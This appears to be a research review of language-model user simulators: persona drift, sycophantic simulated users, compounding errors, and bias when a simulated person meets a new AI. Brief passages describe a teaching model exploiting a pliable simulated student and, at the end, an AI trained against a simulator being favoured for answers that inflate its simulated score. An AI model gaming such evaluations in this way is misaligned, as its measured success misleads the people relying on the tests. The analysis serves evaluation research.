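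For models that were only prompted, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 18 percentage points, but each of those changes was an average over only three datasets and was within two standard errors of zero. Merrill and Srivastava trained six versions further on real transcripts. Two of these became less recognisable, by 5 and 9 points, with much smaller standard errors, while both versions of Qwen became more recognisable, by 8 to 10 points. This is weak evidence that simulated speakers generally become less recognisable as a conversation goes on.

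The design also limits what the test could find, because at each step the models received only a description of the speaker and the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting (several hundred words). An early mistake could affect the end of a long meeting only if it influenced the turns in between.

### Agreeing too readily

The AI says road charges can pay for better buses. The real woman writes "ok" and asks how long to boil an egg. The simulated woman calls the same remark a great point and says she had never thought of it that way.

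A simulator can be easy to persuade even when it has explicit instructions about what the person prefers. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier research in which a teaching model could easily convince a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The teaching model learned to exploit this, which made the exercise a much less useful test of teaching.

Simulated customers also accommodate mistakes that annoy real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline task in which the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago and the agent brings up the wrong reservation. The human customer answered "No", then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation it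 had found. Zhou and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a pattern, so it can't establish how often this happens or whether simulated users become easier to persuade over time. But every concession goes into the conversation history, where it can influence later replies.

### Treating a mistake as fact

The real woman takes the bus, but once the simulated woman has said that she cycles to work, her later opinions can follow from that mistake. On turn 40 she may worry about lorries, and on turn 90 she may welcome anything that takes cars off the road. Each step is reasonable given the last, and together they could raise her rating of the road charge by several points.

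Mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the knowledge and plan they needed for long tasks, so that only execution could go wrong. The models became more likely to make a mistake when their input contained their own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that the difficulty of handling long inputs did not fully explain it. Making a model larger didn't reduce the effect, but having it reason before answering did. ReUST also requires reasoning at every turn, though Teja and colleagues did not test whether it works for the same reason.

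The experiment didn't simulate users, so applying its result to simulated people is an inference. If it does apply, the one-step error rises as mistakes build up in the history. As an invented example, suppose a simulator starts with a 1% chance of a mistake per turn, and each mistake in the history raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points. After 1,800 turns it would have made about 177 mistakes on average, compared with 18 at a constant 1%. After the first day's 20 turns, the average would be about 0.2 mistakes in either case, so a short trial could miss the effect. A replay test would miss it at any length, since none of the simulator's mistakes stay in the history.

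A simulated user's mistakes are also harder to catch than a wrong answer in a task. Nothing in the transcript contradicts the cycling or otherwise shows that it is false.

### Gaps that exist from the start

Other differences appear too early to be the result of slow drift. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail tasks for customer-service agents, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, began its second message with "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is".

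Over whole conversations, GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" and "sorry" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, compared with 29% for people. On a 0-to-100 index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

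Most of these figures average over every message, so on their own they can't show whether the gap between simulated users and people was there from the start or grew during the conversation. An exception is the share of words that users put into their first two messages, which was 43% for GPT-5-mini and 32% for people on a subset of 50 tasks. This difference might partly reflect conversation length, since the first two messages make up more of a short conversation.

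In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did retail tasks from the same benchmark. Their conversations were similar to simulated ones in number of turns and words per turn, but the simulated users were polite in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions in 19%, compared with 10%. Simulation also worked better for some people than for others. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users averaged 11.7 percentage points across difficulty levels for speakers of Standard American English, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

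Easier customers can inflate an agent's success rate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. They tried to fix the simulator by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On the 50-task subset, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

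In a 90-day simulation, a constant gap in behaviour can still produce a growing error in the conclusion. If the simulated woman is too agreeable by the same amount every day, a chart of her agreeableness by day will be flat, but the excess can push her rating further off over time, like the steady bias in the previous section.

### Training a simulator to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The simulator held whole conversations with a fixed partner, and the judge scored each of its messages against the description. It therefore trained on conversations containing its own earlier messages, unlike a model that only learns to copy recorded conversations.

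Training raised the average consistency score from 0.62 to 0.98 for the chat partner, from 0.82 to 0.99 for the student and from 0.66 to 0.90 for the patient. Abdulhai and colleagues report that inconsistency fell by over 55%. The reductions calculated from the scores are larger, ranging from 72% for the patient to 97% for the student. Training also helped in longer conversations. The patient's score fell only from 0.95 at 10 utterances to 0.88 at 60, and the other two roles stayed at 0.97 or above.

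Ordinary training on example conversations raised the chat partner's score just as much, but left the patient's score at 0.56, below where it started. The examples came from language models, so they contained many of the faults that the researchers wanted to remove. In the reinforcement learning, the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so a model could learn to score well without becoming more consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement.

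### Consistency is not accuracy

A more basic objection is that people change. One of the simulated patients, Henry, is a 47-year-old construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off the therapist's first four questions. At the fifth, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marked this reply as inconsistent with his description, which lowered his score to 0.8. But a guarded man who opens up a little after persistent questions is believable, and helping him do so is part of a therapist's job.

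Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure takes a narrow and static view of identity, and that it may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. In a separate check of ten conversations per role, the trained simulated patient scored 80% for keeping to its goals and 40% for adaptivity. This check covered only trained models, so we can't tell whether training made the patient less adaptable.

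The goal-following test has a similar limitation. A real traveller who finds that Monday is full might well jump to Friday, or go back and change the hotel after booking the train. Teja and colleagues note that real users backtrack, so their success rate measures how closely the simulator follows a plan rather than how human it is.

In the road charge example, suppose the description says that the woman would rate the statement at 40, and training rewards the simulator for keeping her there. On day 90 her simulated rating is 40 and her real one is 48, an error of 8 points. That is smaller than the original simulator's error of 14 points, which came from letting her drift to 62. But the consistent simulator would also give 40 after 90 days with a different AI, or with no AI, so it would estimate that every AI has zero effect on her rating. Anyone using it to check whether an AI manipulates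 people would find no manipulation, however manipulative the AI was.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that staying in character is not enough to get people's decisions right. In their real customer-service conversations, 51% of customers gave the business their contact details. Simulated customers did so in 10% to 26% of conversations when played by three role-playing models designed to stay in character, and in 6% to 80% when played by general-purpose models. Some general-purpose models also had rates that were far too low, so the comparison doesn't show that an emphasis on consistency caused the low rates. The researchers' own 7-billion-parameter simulator, trained with rewards for both outcome and path, reached 50.5%. Another model trained on the same conversations, with a method that focuses on individual responses, reached only 13%.

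A simulated person's biography should stay consistent. If a woman says on turn 5 that she grew up in Leeds and on turn 500 that she grew up in Lisbon, the simulation isn't plausible, and no argument from the AI could justify the change. Her opinions, however, can change for good reasons. A simulator could hold her biography fixed and let her opinions move, but a description written on day 0 isn't enough to set how far they should move. That takes records of how real people's opinions changed, or didn't, over similar conversations. Without such records, a judge can't tell whether a move from 40 to 48 is drift or the change the real woman went through.

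## Does the drift keep growing or level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a language model's drift from its instructions settles at a steady level, though people often assume it grows with every turn. They also argue that reminding the model of its goal lowers the level at which the drift settles.

### The case for levelling off

At each turn, they compare the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the original goal and reads the same conversation history. Writing q for the tested model's probabilities for what comes next and p for the reference's, the divergence on turn t is

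D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t) = the average of log(q_t / p_t) over text drawn from q_t

It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. They then propose a rule for how it changes:

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g is the systematic change, η is random disturbance of limited size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, it acts as a restoring force, pulling the divergence back toward a resting level. If that level is 10 and the force removes half of any excess each turn, a divergence of 18 would fall to 14, then 12, then 11. The arithmetic is the same as for a carry-over factor below 1. The rule assumes a restoring force, so evidence that one exists has to come from measurements.

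Dongre and colleagues looked for a resting level by fitting a straight line to the change in drift from one turn to the next, D_(t+1) − D_t = a + bD_t, where D_t is the drift at turn t. If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by falls. The resting level is −a/b, where the expected change is zero.

They ran two kinds of experiment. In one, models rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules (three bullet points, academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while new instructions conflicted with those rules, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. In the other, three open-weight models played customers in τ-bench, the airline and retail tasks described earlier. In both, divergence fluctuated but did not climb steadily.

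Reminders lowered the average divergence in τ-bench by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's scores for staying aligned with the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated resting level with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### How much eight turns can show

Eight turns give only seven changes, which are very few points for fitting a line. The negative slopes are also weaker evidence of a restoring force than they look. Suppose the divergence is a fixed average, m, plus independent noise on each turn, with no restoring force. Then D_(t+1) − D_t equals m − D_t plus noise, so the fitted slope is −1 and the "resting level" is just m. Three of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report are within 0.05 of −1. That fits their claim that divergence wasn't growing, but it doesn't show a restoring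 force. In series this short, even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope.

The figure of 17.6 comes from a fit with a slope of −2.44. Taken literally, this slope means that any deviation from 17.6 changes sign on the next turn and becomes 1.44 times as large, so the divergence would never settle there. The fit also gives GPT-4.1 a resting level of 1.8 when the reference is GPT-4.1 itself, though that level should be close to zero. The τ-bench averages are better evidence that reminders help, since they don't depend on the fitted line.

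A larger study with newer models, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), found no levelling off. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 from each side. Four judge models scored how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. A two-sentence reminder slowed the later part of the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35% to 38%. Instructions written to correct the behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87%, but the program that wrote them had access to the judges' ratings on the same scale used to measure success.

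Leins and colleagues point out that their result need not contradict the earlier one. An airline agent's questions about the booking keep reminding a simulated customer of the goal, while a friend chatting about school doesn't restate the student's diagnosis. The two studies also measure different things. A symptom score can't fall below 0, so it has to stop falling eventually, but at 0 the simulated student would have no visible ADHD.

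Other results depend on the measure too. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports that six models given explicit character descriptions kept to their characters' knowledge, relationships and traits throughout a simulated story. Their average scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and did not typically decline. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves stayed stable over a conversation, while the signs of the persona that observers could see in their behaviour faded. The simulated woman could therefore keep rating the road charge at 40 whenever asked, while talking more and more like a supporter.

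### An error that both models accept

Even a flat divergence would be only limited evidence that the drift had leveled off, because both models read the same history and the measure doesn't compare a real conversation with a simulated one. If the simulated woman wrongly says that she cycles to work, GPT-4.1 may then write as a cyclist too. The divergence can return to zero while the error remains in the conversation.

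GPT-4.1 is also a language model, not a person, so a simulator that matched its responses on every turn could still have the same faults, such as the excessive politeness that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

### A flat line still adds up

Suppose we had the ideal reference, the real woman herself. Let P be the probability distribution of her conversations with the AI and Q the distribution of the simulator's conversations with the same AI. Each is a product of factors for the person's messages and the AI's answers, and in the ratio P/Q the AI's factors cancel. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

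log(P/Q) = Σ log[P(x_t | h_t) / Q(x_t | h_t)]

where x_t is the person's message on turn t and h_t is everything before it. Averaging both sides over her real conversations gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ average of KL(P(· | h_t) ‖ Q(· | h_t))

The divergence between whole conversations equals the sum of the average divergences on each turn. If every turn contributes the same amount c, the total after T turns is cT. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) derives the same linear growth for random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The rule also holds with P and Q swapped, as long as the average is over histories that the simulator wrote. The swapped version matches the measure that Dongre and colleagues use.

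The total divergence can grow in a straight line even when a graph of divergence per turn is flat. At 0.01 per turn, the total over 90 days is 18. A reader who knew both distributions and saw the woman's full record would then have, on average, evidence equivalent to odds of about 66 million to 1 that it came from her, compared with 1.01 to 1 after one turn. The total levels off only if the divergence per turn shrinks towards zero quickly enough for the sum to stay finite.

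### When the final rating escapes

The divergence of the final rating can't exceed the divergence of the whole conversation, and it can be far smaller if the effect of early differences on the woman's state fades.

The earlier example, with a bias of 0.05 points and noise of 0.5 points per turn, can show how much forgetting matters. If the real and simulated ratings follow the same rule except for the bias, and we ignore the ends of the scale, each turn adds 0.05² / (2 × 0.5²), or 0.005, to the divergence between the two complete series of ratings.

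| KL divergence between real and simulated | After 20 turns | After 300 turns | After 1,800 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete series of ratings | 0.1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Final rating only, L = 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Final rating only, L = 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Final rating only, L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When L is 1, the final rating differs as much as the whole series. When L is 0.99, the difference in the final rating has almost stopped growing by day 15, when it is close to the 5 points calculated earlier, though the series keeps diverging. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different kind of model. In that model, the limit for a whole run also applies to any label attached to the end of the run, but agreement over an unlimited time needs a separate assumption, such as differences that shrink.

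### Settling in the wrong place

A simulation can also level off because it settles at a value of its own. Suppose the real woman's opinion moves towards 48 and the simulator's towards 62, and each closes 1% of the remaining distance per turn. Starting from 40, the simulated rating passes 60 on day 12 and hardly moves after day 20. It would end at 62 even if she had started at 90. Once both ratings have settled, the simulated one is stable but 14 points too high.

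Experiments in which language models repeatedly process their own or each other's text suggest that such resting places are common. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 steps, with each model seeing only the text from the step before. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it), and ran every chain five times. For toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, they fitted a line predicting the final value from the initial one:

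final = I + s × initial

The initial differences persist in full if s is 1, and the starting text has no effect if s is 0. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards I/(1 − s), where it settles. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the pull towards that value.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a resting value. Toxicity quickly fell close to zero. The pull toward the resting value was weakest when models had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they only had to continue the text, which is probably closer to what a user simulator does in open conversation. Results after one step also predicted later results poorly. With the instruction to take inspiration, Mistral 7B's text was at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

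Drift can also settle into a cycle rather than a single state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase their own paraphrases 15 times and found that the wording tended to alternate between two similar forms. Switching between four models did not break the cycle, so a conversation between two different models may still be drawn toward patterns they share.

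For the road charge, opinions matter more than wording. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025), two copies of a model started with assigned opinions on a five-point scale and argued for five rounds about statements such as "The global distribution of wealth is fair." The experiment covered 12 topics, six models and every pairing of starting opinions, with 25 discussions for each. Most of the movement came in the first round or two, typically towards one point for each topic. That point was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion. So if a model's own answer on road charges were 75, a simulated woman who started at 40 might move towards 75 whatever the AI said.

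The pull varied between models. The two most capable models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, changed their opinions least, and their partner's opinion had relatively more influence on them. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families can end up with opinions outside the range the participants started with, which could not happen if they were only averaging those opinions.

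Newer models still differ widely. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten simulated people discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. All six models tested used the same descriptions and procedure. The standard deviation of opinions within each group, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, started at about 24 points and ended at 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 18 with Claude Sonnet 5.

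In another version, the simulated people answered the same questionnaire every round but heard no arguments. With Claude Opus 5, the spread shrank to 7 points without discussion and to 8 with it. With GPT-4.1, it grew to 30 without discussion and shrank to 17 with it. Much of the movement that looks like persuasion can therefore come from the model simulating the people. Describing the personas as strongly committed to one side helped only partly. Nobody then switched sides without discussion, but 40% of Claude Opus 5's simulated people did with it.

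People in a discussion also influence one another, so some convergence is realistic. *DEBATE* (2025) compares simulated discussions with those of 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Without training on such discussions, the simulated participants agreed with one another too quickly and too much. Training on human discussions brought measures of their stance closer to the human ones. But running a simulation on its own messages was still harder than predicting opinions from the human history.

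The other AI in the conversation can also change where the drift levels off. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, first had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns, and used the content and style of each model's last message to find its usual end point. When they then paired different models, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. The same simulator could therefore settle in different places depending on how forceful or pliable the other AI is.

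## What happens when the simulated person meets a different AI?

A simulator learns from people's conversations with existing AIs, but researchers mostly want to know how people would respond to a new one. Policy shift is the difference between the AI in the training conversations and the AI the simulated person talks to.

A simulator could talk to any AI without error if it had learned the right response to every possible conversation, but its training data contain only conversations that the old AI helped produce. If the woman's records come from an AI that gives both sides of every question, they can't show how she reacts when an AI argues for the road charge three days in a row. The simulator will still write a reply, based on other people's conversations or the underlying model's general tendencies, and a replay test on the old records can't show whether that reply is right.

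Suh and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse while an AI is in training, because its answers keep changing and can lead to conversations unlike those the simulator learned from. The one-step error, ε, then depends on the AI as well as the simulator.

Policy shift also makes comparisons between AIs less reliable, because an error cancels only if it is the same with both. If the woman's simulated final rating is 2 points too high with the familiar AI and 9 points too high with the new one, the comparison will overstate the new AI's effect on her rating by 7 points. Comparing an AI with no AI is even harder, because chat logs contain almost nothing about how her opinions would develop without the chats.

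### A good shop assistant and a bad one

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected data for a direct test in *ConvApparel*. They had 897 people shop for clothes by chatting with an AI, and randomly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant instructed to be unhelpful, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. Reported frustration was higher with the unhelpful assistant (0.16 against 0.06), and satisfaction was lower (0.23 against 0.38).

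With these data, researchers can train a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant, let it talk to the bad one, and compare its reactions with those of real people. In a shorter account of the project, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that a language model with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. They also tested two simulators that used real conversations, one as examples in its input and the other as training data. Both expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although neither had any data from the bad assistant.

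So a simulator can respond sensibly to an AI outside its training data. But the two assistants were fairly similar, since both sold clothes, and the conversations averaged fewer than four turns.

### Labels that give away the ending

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a common way to simulate a particular kind of person, such as someone who is easily frustrated. Researchers collect conversations with an existing AI. A language model then reads each complete conversation and writes a label for it, such as "easily frustrated" or "bought the shoes". The researchers train the simulator to predict each of the user's messages from the label and the conversation up to that point. To test a new AI, they give the simulator a label and have it converse with that AI.

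The label depends partly on what the old AI did. For example, a customer may have ended up frustrated because the old AI gave useless answers. Given the label "frustrated", the simulator may write angry messages even to an AI whose answers are perfect. This is look-ahead bias, in which information about how a conversation ended influences the messages that came before.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example in which a customer makes a vague request and the AI recommends one of two items. Customers buy 80% of the time when the AI recommends item 1 and 20% of the time when it recommends item 0. The old AI recommended each item half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If the label records whether the customer bought anything, the simulator gives half of its simulated customers the label "purchase", and those customers buy whatever the AI recommends. A new AI that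 always recommends item 1 would therefore succeed with 80% of real customers but still only 50% of simulated ones.

More generally, for a given label, each turn multiplies the probability of a simulated conversation by an error factor:

P(label | conversation up to the person's message) / P(label | the same conversation plus the AI's answer)

Both probabilities come from conversations with the old AI. In the example, the factor for a purchase of item 1 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the true rate of 0.8 by this factor gives the simulated rate of 0.5. The factor is 1 on any turn where the AI's answer carries no information about the label.

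This error is easy to miss because, with the old AI, the simulator would give the correct overall success rate of 50%. You would have to break the results down by item to see that simulated customers buy both items equally often.

The same thing can happen with a description of a person. If someone writes the woman's description after her 90 days, "came round to road charges" obviously reveals the outcome. "Open to new ideas about transport" is less obvious, but the writer may have inferred it from her response to an unusually persuasive AI. With that description, the simulated woman might become more supportive of the charge even when the new AI never mentions traffic.

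In ordinary chats from WildChat, real users took 4.3 turns on average, while a simulator trained with summaries of whole conversations took 7.4. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute the extra turns to the simulator prolonging the conversation until it matches the summary.

### Why the variance explodes

One might hope to correct such a simulation afterwards by giving some conversations more weight than others. If a conversation is twice as likely with real people as in the simulation, it gets a weight of 2. The weight for the person's side of a whole conversation is a product with one ratio per message:

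W_T = Π P_new(x_t | h_t, z) / P_sim(x_t | h_t, z)

As before, x_t is the person's message, h_t is the conversation before it, and z is the label. P_new is the true probability of the message among people who talk to the new AI and end up with that label. P_sim is the simulator's probability for the message, learned from conversations with the old AI.

The weights average 1, but their spread grows. If V_t is the variance of the ratio on turn t, the average squared weight is multiplied by 1 + V_t on that turn. So if V_t is at least some η > 0 on every turn, whatever has happened before, the variance of W_T is at least

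(1 + η)^T − 1

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a case in which a stricter AI lowers the success rate from 100% to 50% for one kind of request and from 50% to 10% for another. The ratio's variance on the first turn is then 0.125. If every later turn contributed as much, the variance of the weights would be 1.03 after six turns and 9.5 after 20. By a standard rule of thumb, a thousand conversations with a weight variance of 9.5 carry about as much information as 95 unweighted ones. After 1,800 turns, the variance would be about 10^92, and no feasible number of simulations would be enough.

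The weights explode, but the woman's rating has to stay between 0 and 100. Testing a different AI also doesn't guarantee the condition, although Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that it does. If the label concerns road charges and the woman is asking how long to boil an egg, her message may carry no information about the label with either AI, and V_t is then 0. If only 20 of the 1,800 turns contributed 0.125 each and the rest contributed 0, the variance would be 9.5, which is bad but not hopeless.

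One experiment measured the effect of switching AIs, using shoe-shopping conversations with 13 AIs of different styles. Simulators were trained on conversations with nine of the AIs and tested on the other four. One of those four had to answer in 40 words or fewer, without pleasantries. Real customers wrote 11.7 words per message to it, and 11.9% of their conversations showed negative sentiment. Simulated customers with after-the-fact labels wrote 25.4 words per message, and 26.8% of their conversations were negative. Across the four test AIs, the estimated variance of the weights grew from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five.

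### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to describe the person using only traits fixed before the conversation began, such as age or initial goal. Another is to have the simulator write down the person's current mood, mental effort and intent before each message, using only the conversation so far. The third is to train the simulator on conversations with several AIs, together with those AIs' instructions, and then include the new AI's instructions in its input.

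A simulator that both tracked the person's state and received the AI's instructions came closest to real customers. With the terse AI, it wrote 11.8 words per message, and 12.2% of its conversations were negative. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance in how much its simulated customers wrote was 1.07 times the human variance, compared with 7.19 times for the standard simulator. The latter estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 16.27.

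Researchers can still test an AI on difficult customers without deciding the outcome in advance. Tennenholtz and colleagues set a simulated customer's starting mood and how quickly the customer loses patience. Whether the customer becomes frustrated then depends on the conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which this happened.

| AI's style | Real customers | Simulated, label "ends frustrated" | Simulated, low patience |
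|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13% | 77% | 39% |
| Empathetic listener | 8% | 78% | 10% |
| Terse matchmaker | 12% | 76% | 32% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 9% | 75% | 15% |

All four AIs look equally bad with the label, but differences between them appear with the low-patience setting. There was no separate group of impatient real customers to check these figures against. For the woman, a comparable setting might be how much a good argument usually changes her opinion, which someone would have to estimate from her behaviour before day 0.

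These remedies remove the bias that comes from labels, but they can't supply missing knowledge of how people respond to an unfamiliar AI. The proof that state tracking avoids the explosion assumes that the simulator is otherwise correct. In the WildChat test, real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations. The simulator that tracked the person's state did so in 30%, compared with 29% for the one trained with summaries of whole conversations.

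### From six turns to 1,800

A real simulator will also have some error left over. To account for it, Tennenholtz and colleagues give an upper bound of (1 + ε)^T − 1 on the variance of the weights after T turns, where ε here is the largest leftover variance per turn. They estimate ε at about 0.01 and approximate the bound as Tε. For the best simulator, the measured variance rose from 0.02 after two turns to 0.05 after five, so they describe the drift as benign for conversations of up to about six turns.

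The approximation drops all the terms in which errors multiply one another. That hardly matters over six turns, but it makes a huge difference over 90 days.

| Turns | Linear approximation, Tε | Full bound, (1 + ε)^T − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.062 |
| 20 (day 1) | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 300 (day 15) | 3 | 19 |
| 1,800 (day 90) | 18 | 60 million |

The actual variance could be far below the bound, especially if most turns are unrelated to the outcome. But mild drift over six turns can't rule out an enormous variance by day 90. To keep the full bound at 0.06 over all 1,800 turns, ε would have to be about 0.00003, roughly 300 times smaller than the estimate.

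### Two copies of one person become two people

Suppose researchers avoid labels, give the simulator only facts from day 0, and start two copies of the simulated woman, one talking with AI A and the other with AI B. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is closer to an observational study, where the people who receive one treatment may differ from those who receive the other. It looks even better than a randomised experiment because the same person appears to receive both treatments.

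This happens because a language model uses the rest of the text to infer whatever the person's description leaves out. In one of their examples, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue as though the man were a serious athlete. If the coach keeps to generalities, the model may portray him as less active. A real man's fitness would be the same whichever coach he met, at least at the start.

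Lin and colleagues write the true effect as the observed difference between the two copies minus the part that arises because the copies have become different people. In the road charge example, AI A might talk about bus timetables and AI B about parking permits, so the woman becomes a driver only in the conversation with B. If the copies end with ratings of 60 and 50, AI A appears to have raised her rating by 10 points more. If 7 of those points come from one copy owning a car, the true effect is 3. The error can also go the other way and hide a real effect.

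To detect this, they ask both copies about traits that the treatment shouldn't change, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call such measures negative controls. If the answers have different distributions, the copies are no longer the same person. Total variation distance measures the difference.

The experiments covered two settings. In one, a simulated survey respondent with a given age and sex read a statement arguing that border security should be a high priority, or one arguing that it should be a low priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other, a simulated person chatted for several turns with an AI instructed to be positive or negative about a particular book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most experiments used 100 simulated people, with 30 trials for each person under each treatment.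 Each question had its own branch of the conversation, so no answer could affect another.

The copies differed substantially in both settings, though the amount varied by model. In the film conversations, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, the oldest and smallest models, showed very little difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less about a person from context. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve. But in the survey, Gemma 3 4B showed the largest difference, so the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

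Some of the measured distance is due to chance. With 30 trials on each side, two identical copies that answered a yes-or-no question at random would differ by about 0.1 on average. Some of the survey's negative controls were also opinions, such as how much priority to give climate change, which a political statement could affect in a real person. Race and citizenship are cleaner tests, but they may miss changes that matter more to the outcome.

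### Specifying more traits

To repair this, Lin and colleagues propose filling in the missing traits before the treatment. They ask both copies about a trait that the description left out, pick one answer at random from the pooled answers, and add it to both descriptions. Then they restart the conversations and repeat the process with more traits.

In the survey, adding traits reduced the difference between copies, but the choice of traits mattered. For several models, adding region, income, education and marital status first made the copies less alike. Adding religion tended to help, as did questions close to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the conversations about books and films, adding traits worked for many models but had little effect on others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the treatments also changed over the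 first few rounds before stabilising, which suggests that differences between the copies had distorted the original estimates.

Specifying whether the woman drives and how she gets to work may therefore be more useful than adding her income and marital status. When the real answer is unknown, picking one at random makes the two copies more like each other, but not more like her.

Specifying a trait also doesn't always hold it fixed. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed simulated people's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They ran 477 test cases on each of five models and counted a shift when the total variation distance exceeded 0.15. The choice shifted in at most 3.6% of cases when the description gave a definite preference on the unrelated matter, but in 38% to 76%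 of cases, depending on the model, when it said the person had no preference.

The models correctly reported, when asked, that the person had no preference, so asking a simulated person about a trait is not enough to check that it has stayed fixed. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colour labels to fund brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. Inventing a definite preference for everyone is not a good fix, because it misrepresents people who have none and can interfere with the effect under study. For Qwen3 32B, some stated preferences reduced the effect of risk attitude on investment-style choices to 82% of its original size.

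Ren and colleagues changed the person's description, not the AI, so their results apply only indirectly to comparisons between AIs. But the results suggest that writing "she has no strong feelings about cars" in the description may not stop the simulator from making the woman a keen motorist in one run and not in the other.

### Training an AI against the simulator

In the cases so far, the differences between the new AI and the old one were unrelated to the simulator's mistakes. This is no longer true when developers train an AI against the simulator and reward it for good simulated outcomes, because training then favours answers for which the simulator predicts a better outcome than would occur with the real person.

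Selection alone can cause this. Suppose an AI can open a conversation in 100 ways, all equally good for the real woman. The simulator's estimate of her satisfaction with each opening has a random error, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each opening's error is the same in every rollout, so running more rollouts won't reduce it. The errors average about zero over all 100 openings, but the highest estimate will be about 12.5 points too high on average, and training will favour that opening. With 10 openings, the highest estimate would be about 7.7 points too high.

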